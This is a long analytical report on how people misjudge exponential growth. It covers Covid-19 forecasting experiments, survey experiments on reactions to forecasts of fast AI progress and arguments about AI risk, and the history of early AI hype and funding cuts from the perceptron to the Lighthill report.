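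Americans' average forecast of Covid-19 cases went from too low to too high within two weeks. In late March, Fansher and colleagues showed people five weekly case totals and asked for forecasts up to nine days ahead. The average forecast for 5 April was 270,000, and the true figure was 341,000. When they repeated the study on 7 April with newer data, the average forecast for 16 April was 752,000, and the true figure was 678,000. Fansher and colleagues suggest that the newer data may have looked closer to a straight line, or that weeks of news coverage may have taught people to expect steep growth. The March average excludes the third of recruits who forecast that a running total would fall.

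Longer forecasts were again too low, among experts as well as the public. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts (mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians) and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The table shows their median forecasts for the United Kingdom by the end of the year.

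| | Experts | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | about 11.8 |

The public underestimated the spread by a factor of 25 but overestimated how deadly the virus was, so their forecast of deaths was not much worse than the experts'. Both groups were too confident in their forecasts. Everyone gave ranges that they were 75% sure contained the true numbers, but for deaths, only 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the public's did.

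### Asking when instead of how many

The 227 Swiss students who estimated cases from a growth rate or a doubling time were half of a larger experiment. Schonger and Sele (2020) report the results for all 459 participants in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. The other half read about the same epidemic but estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases, and how much time it would gain if hand-washing and distancing lengthened the doubling time from three days to eight.

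The measures would have gained about 50 days. The median answer was 50 days among students who read doubling times and 60 among those who read growth rates. Only 36% of the doubling-time group underestimated the benefit, compared with 87% of students who read the same doubling times but were asked how many cases the measures would prevent.

Time is easier because the formula for exponential growth, solved for time, contains a logarithm:

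t = d × log₂(N/y₀)

Here y₀ is the starting number, N is the target and d is the doubling time. A person who misjudges the number of cases by a factor of four is off by only two doublings, or six days. This makes errors smaller, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of students who leaned the wrong way also fell.

The same change of question works for AI. Going from one-hour to 64-hour tasks takes three years if task length doubles every six months, and six years if it doubles every year. People who disagree about the speed of progress are then disagreeing about a three-year difference, which most people can picture. Schonger and Sele tested only whether students understood the benefit of the measures, not whether they supported them.

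### Understanding, worry and party

Surveys of the general public found a much weaker link between understanding and caution than the experiments did. For *The Coronavirus Exponential*, Podkul, Vittert and colleagues (2020) gave 2,312 American adults two problems around the start of April. In the first, ten people catch a disease and each infected person passes it to ten more the following day. Nine out of ten respondents gave a number for day ten that was below the official answer of ten billion. But ten billion is more than the population of the Earth, so a low answer could be common sense.

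The second problem described a joke that each recipient forwards to two friends and asked which of three lines on a chart showed its spread. The correct line was the steepest, and 57% picked it. Respondents who recognised the curve were no more worried about catching Covid-19 than those who did not. However, the pollsters had asked about worry earlier in the survey, so the result cannot show whether explaining exponential growth would have changed how worried people were.

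Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, extended the question to Chile, China, Italy and the United States. They asked how long a flu that starts with one person would take to infect a city of a million if each infected person infects two others a day. They counted "three weeks" as correct. In the first three countries, people also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were, without an order from the authorities, to wear a mask, avoid crowds, keep children at home and avoid hospitals. In the United States, the questions were about lifting restrictions.

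| Country | Chose "three weeks" | Did understanding predict caution? | Did fear or worry predict caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 14% | No | No |
| China | 17.5% | No | Yes, for three of four behaviours |
| Italy | 22.1% | No | Yes, for all four |
| United States | 13.3% | Yes, for views on policy | Yes |

In Italy, people who said Covid-19 horrified them rated themselves 6 to 11 points more likely to take each precaution. In China, people who chose "three weeks" were 3 to 7.5 points less likely to take precautions than people who chose "two months".

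The flu question is an unreliable measure of understanding, though. Read literally, it makes the number of infected people triple every day, so the whole city is infected in 13 days and "two weeks" is the better answer. "Three weeks" is right if each person infects others only once. Understanding also had little room to affect mask-wearing in Chile, where the average person already put the chance of wearing a mask at 92%.

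Other results suggest that understanding does matter. In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers showed 403 Americans an invented outbreak. Those who scored higher on a numeracy test rated it as more dangerous and were more supportive of strict measures. In *Coronavirus Perceptions and Economic Anxiety*, Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues found that beliefs about the virus's risks affected how anxious people were about the economy.

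These apparently conflicting findings can be reconciled. The four-country survey measured a general skill, while Lammers's third study changed what people expected from Covid-19. Someone can be good at calculating doubling without applying it to the news, and someone who is bad at it can believe an alarming forecast from a trusted source. An explanation probably changes opinions when it gives people a new number for something they already fear.

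In Lammers's first study, conservatives underestimated growth more than liberals did, though they gave higher numbers than liberals for the first three days. Lammers and colleagues link the difference to President Trump's focus on the low early counts, but they did not measure whether participants had heard or believed him.

In the American part of the four-country survey, the odds of worrying more about lifting restrictions too early than too late were about three times as high for Democrats as for Republicans, with other factors held constant. Worry about catching the virus multiplied the odds by 3.7. Understanding the growth, as shown by choosing "three weeks" instead of "two months", multiplied them by 2.1, so it was less strongly associated with opinion than party or worry was.

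### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who warn about AI often compare it to Covid-19, as a viral essay did in February 2026. The comparison makes the argument from exponential growth look stronger than it is, because that argument was unusually easy to make about the epidemic. Cases doubled every three days, officials published the count daily, the danger was visible, and people knew what they could do about it.

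AI progress is far slower than the spread of Covid-19 was. At the March rate, cases doubled five times in 15 days, so a listener who doubted a forecast could check it within a month. At AI's doubling time of seven months, five doublings take almost three years. People may also need to live with exponential growth before they take it seriously. Lammers and colleagues cite research from Israel in which living through the hyperinflation of the early 1980s made people more receptive to information that corrects the bias. With AI, the public has fewer chances to learn from its own forecasts, though governments have more time to prepare if the forecasts are right.

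The daily counts had flaws, and researchers had to estimate the true number of infections from deaths. But people knew what a case was and that more cases meant more illness, so the third premise of the growth argument, that the measured quantity matters, needed almost no defence. AI has no measure that the public understands as easily. The time horizon is one research group's estimate, it changes when the group tests a new model, and outsiders need both the tasks and the success rate explained to them. Even someone who accepts the trend has to work out what longer tasks mean for a hospital or a school.

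People could see the danger of Covid-19 partly because other countries were further along. Hutzler and colleagues note that people compared case numbers at home with those in Italy, which had Europe's first major outbreak. No country is a few weeks ahead on AI in the same sense. People could look instead to an occupation that AI changes early, such as programming. But while a virus infects Italians and Britons in the same way, a nurse has good reason to doubt that her job will follow the same path as a programmer's.

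If worry drives caution, campaigners might do better to frighten people about AI than to explain doubling times. Podkul and colleagues gave health officials similar advice, but told them not to exaggerate, because they need the public's trust for longer than one campaign. Exaggerating is riskier with AI, where the forecast is harder to check. Fear would make people cautious whether or not the trend continued, so public fear would not be evidence that the growth argument had persuaded anyone.

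The last difference is that a person convinced of exponential growth had a clearer course of action in the pandemic than with AI. Staying at home was simple and slowed the growth that people feared. Even so, the German students who understood the growth better were clearly more supportive only of contact limits, the policy most obviously linked to infection. Someone convinced that AI will keep doubling might retrain, buy shares in chip companies, demand regulation or argue for building it faster, so people who accept the same forecast can want opposite policies.

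## Survey experiments on forecasts of fast AI progress

In the Covid-19 experiments, psychologists helped some people work through the doublings and then measured whether their forecasts and opinions changed. Nobody appears to have published an exact equivalent for AI. Researchers have instead asked Americans what computers can already do, told them that AI will replace workers by a given year, and shown them headlines, stories and arguments about AI risk. Most of these experiments test how people react to the conclusion of the growth argument without showing them the trend behind it.

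### Does growth bias explain why people underestimate AI?

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (*Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, 2024), the business researchers Nathan Meikle of the University of Kansas and Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah claim that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias. They also claim that people reject the unwelcome consequences of fast progress, even when these follow from a growth rate they predicted themselves. The two problems would need different remedies, because a calculator can correct people's arithmetic but cannot make them accept an unwelcome result.

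The university's press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, describes two experiments on several hundred Americans. For one question, participants imagined a future 20 years from now in which AIs were as intelligent as humans, and said how positive they felt about it. Meikle had tested the same two claims in six studies for his doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), which gives far more detail. The figures that follow come from the dissertation, not the 2024 paper. Meikle recruited all his participants on Mechanical Turk and paid them 10 to 30 cents each.

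In the press release, Meikle illustrates the bias by asking whether people would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and values the penny at "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct value is 2⁶⁴ cents, or about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. Whoever made the error, it is an underestimate, which is consistent with the bias.

In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or had already done it. Computers had beaten humans at matching images in 2015 and had beaten professional poker players in 2017, but the median answer for both was 2020. Meikle dated computers' ability to identify types of cancer to 2016, but the median answer was 2030, and 15% of participants said "never".

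These errors show that many people had missed the news about AI, which is different from misjudging a growth rate. Someone could know exactly how fast computing power doubles and never have heard of the poker match. Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable. Meikle's evidence on cancer came from a television report about IBM's Watson system, which had chosen the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, but choosing a treatment is a different task from identifying a cancer.

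In a separate study, 455 people estimated how a one-dollar bank deposit would grow, and most guessed too low, as in the earlier laboratory experiments. None of them made a forecast about AI, and the dissertation's evidence of poor knowledge of AI comes from a different group. The dissertation therefore does not test whether underestimating compound growth causes people to underestimate AI.

Meikle put questions from two older expert surveys to 388 members of the public. Their median dates were earlier than the experts', though he had expected later ones.

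| Event | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of AI that does most jobs as well as a typical human | 2040 | 2045 |
| 90% chance of the same | 2055 | 2075 |
| 50% chance that a computer passes for human in an hour of typed conversation | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of the same | 2050 | 2075 |

The experts had answered several years earlier, and many were attending conferences on human-level AI, so they were not an especially sceptical group. If exponential growth bias strongly shaped people's expectations of AI, the public should have predicted later dates than these experts did. Perhaps people who name a year for human-level AI rely on films, news stories or a round number rather than extrapolating a trend.

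### Unwelcome conclusions

Meikle's evidence that people resist unwelcome conclusions is stronger, because it comes from three randomised experiments whose results all point the same way.

In one experiment, 802 people built their own forecast. They chose how human intelligence compares with that of computers (100, 1,000 or a million times higher or lower) and how much more intelligent computers become each year (1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250%). The survey then calculated the result after 50 years. Someone who had chosen "humans are 1,000 times more intelligent" and 50% growth read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans (1.5⁵⁰ ÷ 1,000 ≈ 640,000). Participants rated their agreement with their own result from 1 to 7. A randomly chosen group answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

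The comparison with chimpanzees is useful because a person who doubts any 50-year extrapolation should doubt it for both species. A gap between the groups therefore suggests that people resist the idea of computers overtaking humans in particular. The other two experiments compared pleasant and unpleasant versions of a future with advanced AI.

| Participants | Versions of the forecast | Average agreement (1 to 7) |
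|---|---|---|
| 802 | Computers far ahead of chimpanzees / of humans | 4.54 / 4.29 |
| 639 | By 2060, computers can do most human tasks, freeing people to pursue their passions / with no consequence named / causing mass unemployment | 4.15 / 4.16 / 3.66 |
| 909 | Computers help with essentially all jobs, bringing prosperity / replace people in them, bringing poverty | 4.09 / 3.48 |

The middle row shows one of four statements that those participants rated, and the scores are averages over all four.

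The gaps are real but small, between about 0.15 and 0.4 standard deviations. If 4 is the neutral point of the scale, even the people who read that computers would overtake humans leaned slightly towards agreeing. They accepted the conclusion a little less readily than the chimpanzee group, which is a weaker finding than that people "reject" it.

The gaps also have explanations other than wishful thinking. Many people probably think computers already outperform chimpanzees, so the forecast about chimpanzees is easier to accept. A person can also believe that computers will do most tasks but doubt, on economic grounds, that mass unemployment will follow. The available growth rates were also far apart. Over 50 years, 1% growth multiplies computer intelligence by 1.6, while 25% multiplies it by about 70,000. Someone who believed in 10% growth had no suitable option and could reasonably reject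 the result.

The gap was wider among the 318 people who chose a growth rate of at least 50% (4.89 for chimpanzees against 4.31 for humans). Meikle interprets this as evidence that fast growth makes people more resistant. But participants chose their rates after reading the word "human" or "chimpanzee", so the two subgroups may have contained different kinds of people, and randomisation no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

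The experiment with 909 people tested directly whether the two biases reinforce each other. Participants read that computers would either take over or help with a number of jobs that grew by 50,000, by 10% or by 50% a year. If people compound less accurately when they dislike the answer, the gap between the "take over" and "help with" versions should have widened as growth became faster. It did not widen significantly (p = 0.28), though Meikle notes that the sample may have been too small to detect the difference. Participants in the fastest condition were also wrongly told that computers would reach essentially all 125 million American jobs by 2055. At 50% a year, starting from 50,000 in 2018, they would do so by 2038.

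### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang compared people who had read a forecast with people who had not, which none of Meikle's experiments did. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen).

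Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried than longer ones. Together, the three groups that read a forecast were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but their support for the policies was no different. According to UC Merced's summary, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), respondents who read about fast AI development expected automation only slightly sooner. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a warning of imminent disruption.

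They based the experiment on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. If so, a closer date should make job losses feel more concrete and alarming. Their explanation for the opposite result is plausible but untested, because they did not ask how credible people found each forecast. The 2060 forecast had a significant effect and the 2026 forecast did not, but this doesn't prove that the 2060 effect was larger, since two similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

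If people did find 2060 more credible, their scepticism about the earlier dates was reasonable. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives AI experts' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation as 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Of the dates Menon and Zhang tested, 2060 is closest to that estimate.

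### What a null result can mean

Menon and Zhang conclude that people's beliefs about automation are "stubborn". Their finding that the forecasts did not change policy views could also have other explanations.

The experiment may have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment could detect a moderate shift in opinion but could easily miss one of 0.05 standard deviations. Combining the three forecast groups reduces the margin of error, which helps explain why a modest rise in worry appeared only in the combined comparison or in one group.

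Another possibility is that people did not believe the forecast. The experiment asked respondents when they expected automation, and telling them that experts expect transformative AI in 2026 changed their dates very little. This limits what the experiment can show about whether people who expect faster progress want different policies. Testing that would take a larger change in expectations, like the one Lammers's exercise in doubling Covid-19 cases produced.

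Some respondents may have believed the forecast before they read it. By March 2024, ChatGPT had been available for more than a year, and anyone who already expected AI to replace many workers would have learned little from the text. Similarly, people who already support a policy have little room to support it more. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the American public supports retraining as well as broader measures, including a job guarantee and universal basic income.

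People may also believe a forecast without changing their minds about policy. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects is mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. The public may also separate these two questions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups in which people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought that retraining or protecting their position was their own responsibility. Someone who thinks this way could become much more worried about AI and still give the same answer about universal basic income.

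The small change in expected dates is more likely if participants disbelieved the forecast or already expected automation soon than if the forecast convinced them but left their policy views unchanged. The control group's expected dates would help to separate the first two explanations. If people who haven't read the forecast already expect automation soon, it was not new to participants. If they expect automation decades from now, and those who read the forecast do too, the readers did not believe it.

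### Stronger results from weaker tests

Other researchers have shown participants arguments and stories about AI risk instead of dates. Many of these concern existential risk, the possibility that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. The reported effects range from small to very large, and the largest come from the studies that do least to rule out other explanations.

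In a pilot by Noah C. Wilson, after about three minutes of material, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But respondents reported these changes themselves, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard, which is a better way to measure change than surveying them once. In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator who also raised counterarguments, and then from the audience.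 The study matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

Respondents' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest did not change it. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 respondents who had heard or read only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

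The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and its average estimate was already far above the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey. There was no control group, the speaker helped to analyse the results, and another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured increase is too large. The event also lasted about an hour, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to a headline or chart they see for seconds.

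An informal online poll used much shorter arguments. About 500 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. Sixty-five percent kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, for an average rise of 1.3 percentage points. One of the arguments was a decoy, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Asking people how compelling they find an argument is therefore a poor way to find out whether it changes their minds.

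An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument in the poll. The text implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, but before reading anything, respondents gave a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. An expert forecast can lower people's estimates if it is less alarming than what they already believed. The argument that AI could develop too fast for people to keep up was among the most effective, which is modestly encouraging for those who rely on growth curves. But the poll included no careful statistical analysis, and each argument had so few respondents that the ranking could be partly chance.

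The largest randomised experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested the effect of news headlines on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in three studies in 2024. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was only 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses. In every group, people considered present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than catastrophes.

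Stories about individual victims raise concern about AI risks slightly more than statistics do. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward and described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about an AI risk such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. The text described either one victim or the scale of the problem in statistics. Concern rose after both, but rose more after the story about one victim. The difference was small (a coefficient of 0.06), and Ward's team attributed it to how vivid people found the stories. A growth curve doesn't describe an individual, so it may raise less concern than a story about one victim would.

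In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. Trippenbach and colleagues name exponential growth bias as one of three reasons why warnings about extinction fail. They argue that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, feels unrealistic because the public has no intuition for the growth it describes.

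Their message test gives no evidence for that explanation, because it compared themes and did not test a warning with and without an explanation of the growth behind it. A low score for extinction could equally be due to the other reasons they offer, that people avoid thoughts of death and struggle with dangers outside their own experience. It could also be because people think extinction is unlikely. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the jobs message could come first without changing anyone's opinion, as Menon and Zhang's results suggest it might.

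Knowing more about AI does not necessarily make people easier to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI professionals rated statements before and after a short reading. None of the readings significantly changed their beliefs.

### No experiment has tested a real growth chart

No published experiment appears to have shown a real chart of AI progress to a random half of its participants and compared their forecasts with the other half's. This is surprising, since people who believe in fast progress rely heavily on such charts. A simple experiment based on Lammers's would show one group the current time horizon and its doubling time, and have another group also work out the next few doublings. Asking both groups whether they expected the trend to continue would distinguish people who cannot do the calculation from those who doubt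 that the trend will continue.

Two related trials were registered in 2026, but no results have been published from either. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people a video explaining either how technology can replace workers or how it can make them more productive, while a control group watched a video on an unrelated economic theorem. They scheduled the fieldwork for 16 to 27 June 2026. The experiment does not vary the speed of AI progress. Fossett and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a trial on how beliefs about technological progress affect what people choose to learn, with an end date of 30 September 2026. They have kept the design secret so that participants cannot read about it in advance.

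The nearest substitute for a survey experiment is a forecasting survey without random assignment. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
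|---|---|---|---|
| Record at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year of the first 8-hour record | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The public expected almost as much progress as the experts for the rest of 2026, but its longer forecast was further below theirs. All three groups' forecasts for 2026 were too low or only just high enough, because METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

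Exponential growth bias does not explain why the public's median date for the record to reach 8 hours is 2037. Suppose a person expects the record to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3 hours in December. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027. If it grew in a straight line, by a little over two hours a year, it would reach 8 hours in 2029, still eight years before the public's median date. The two medians come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's beliefs, and some people may have answered each question without thinking about the other. But anyone who did hold both beliefs would expect progress to slow sharply after 2026.

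## Two AI booms and their collapses, 1958 to 1993

People who expect AI progress to slow can point to two earlier booms that collapsed. In the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s, researchers made large promises for AI, and governments and companies paid for the work but later cut much of the funding. AI researchers call such a collapse of funding and interest an AI winter. Popular accounts of both episodes depend on a few famous quotations, some of which are unreliable.

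### The perceptron in the newspapers and in the laboratory

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo to learn to sort images. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Five days later, as Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recalls, the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

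The machine did not exist yet. The Navy had shown reporters a simulation, run on an IBM 704 computer, that learned in about 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The Digital Computer Newsletter (1958), a Navy publication, estimated that the pilot model would be finished in about a year.

Rosenblatt (1958) explained the design in his laboratory's magazine. Light sensors connect at random to "association units", which fall into two sets. Signals from one set favour "square", signals from the other favour "circle", and the machine gives the answer with the larger total. During training, the experimenter forces the correct answer, and the active units in the set for that answer become stronger. A new square tends to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the total for "square" is usually larger. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with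 100 units in each set, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on a shape it had already seen and 85% on a new one. With unlimited training, both rates would approach 88.7%.

The exaggeration came from the Navy and Rosenblatt, not from journalists. The Navy's newsletter announced a system that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", and Rosenblatt's article opens with the same phrase. Later in the article, he admits that the design he had worked out by then could not form categories by itself. Without an experimenter to correct it, it ended up giving the same answer to every input.

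Some of the predictions came true much later. The Times also reported that future perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly into other languages. Neural networks, the perceptron's descendants, now do all of this.

### Simon's four predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with his colleague Allen Newell, and made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions and Simon's evidence. Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

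| Prediction for 1967 | Evidence in 1957 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | Several programs knew the rudiments of chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Newell and Simon's program found proofs of known theorems in logic | Came true decades late |
| Critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | A computer in Illinois composed using Palestrina's counterpoint | Late; in 1997 an audience mistook a program's imitation of Bach for Bach |
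| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs | The logic program also served to predict how people solve problems | Has not happened |

The philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon about the chess forecast in an email exchange published as Rapaport and Simon (1998). Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is a generous description of the chess forecast, which was off by 30 years. But anyone who concluded from the missed forecast in 1967 that computers would never do these things was more wrong.

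Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people overstate it. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But this qualification is about which jobs people would do, so it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines could do. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Simon also wrote that year of machines that could replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

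The most extravagant quotation of the period is doubtful. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser also distrusted the article because the reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagined Stanford's robot Shakey exploring the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A safer source for Minsky's optimism is his 1967 book, in which he predicted that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

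### Dreyfus's objection

The most influential case against these forecasts was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Dreyfus found that one area of AI after another had quick success with easy tasks, then diminishing returns. In machine translation, programmers soon built a mechanical dictionary that translated word by word. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the field over the next ten years, but no program could choose the right meaning of a word from its context. Newell and Simon's chess program, on which Simon had based further optimistic claims, lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

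Optimists replied that every program was a step forward. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the field's first major anthology, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by this definition, someone who had climbed a tree for the first time could claim "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". The climber does get closer to the moon, and his measured height rises steadily, but the tree ends and the rest of the journey needs a rocket. An early success is therefore evidence about the goal only if the method that produced it can go the whole way. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the "first step fallacy". Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation and had observed that the problems solved early, though many, were the simplest ones.

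Dreyfus also argued that the methods of his day would reach a limit. Most programs searched through possibilities. This works well in draughts, because captures are compulsory and a program can look up to 20 moves ahead. In chess, the possibilities grow exponentially. If each player has 30 legal moves a turn, a program faces 900 sequences after two turns and 729 million after six. Dreyfus argued that human players avoid searching them all by noticing which part of the board matters, and that nobody knew how to program this.

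Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Papert's criticism had some merit for chess. An MIT program beat Dreyfus in 1967, and Deep Blue later beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. Faster computers thus overcame much of the combinatorial explosion that Dreyfus thought decisive.

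Dreyfus wrote that digital computers could not master language or pattern recognition. Taken literally, this was also wrong, but the computers that have since mastered them learn from examples, whereas the programs he criticised followed explicit rules. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's paper weak, but judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

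Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy allows for this outcome. Alchemists never turned lead into gold, but nuclear physicists did, after everyone had abandoned the alchemists' methods. Kurzweil later argued similarly, in reply to Paul Allen, that a new method takes over when the old one stalls. He expected the new method to arrive in time to keep the trend going, but Dreyfus's comparison implies no date, and in AI the replacement took decades.

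### Minsky and Papert, Lighthill and the funding cuts

In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what Rosenblatt's kind of machine could not compute. The simplest example is "exclusive or", in which the answer should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by adjustable weights and answers 1 whenever

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

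where θ is a threshold. With both inputs at 0 the answer must be 0, so θ cannot be negative. With one input at 1 the answer must be 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, and so greater than θ, and the unit answers 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. No amount of training can find weights that do not exist.

A network with an extra layer of adjustable units can solve the problem, but researchers had no good method of training one. Minsky and Papert guessed that work on such networks would also be "sterile", which proved wrong in the 1980s, when researchers popularised a training method called backpropagation. According to the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, the belief that the book had proved neural networks hopeless took hold because the rival, rule-based approach was becoming established, along with its claim to resources. In *One AI or Many?* (1988),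 Papert compared the standard history to a fairy tale in which he had a part.

Funders cut machine translation first. In 1966 a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reported that useful machine translation was not in sight, and American funding for it largely ended. The panel's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had listened to the optimists at a public discussion in 1961 and said he was "not at all converted".

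In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned a review from the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, which appeared in 1973. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but not of the attempt to join them in a general science of machine intelligence. He also stressed how the number of possibilities a program had to consider exploded when it moved from toy problems to real ones. That year the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in which he argued against three researchers, including Donald Michie, who ran Britain's leading AI laboratory in Edinburgh. The government then ended support for AI at all but two universities. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the review to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

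Another cause of the American cuts was a 1973 law that barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from funding work without a direct military purpose. Congress passed it because it was worried during the Vietnam War about military influence on universities. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and it had given most of the money to MIT and Stanford without formal competition. The law would have hurt AI research even if AI programs had been improving quickly.

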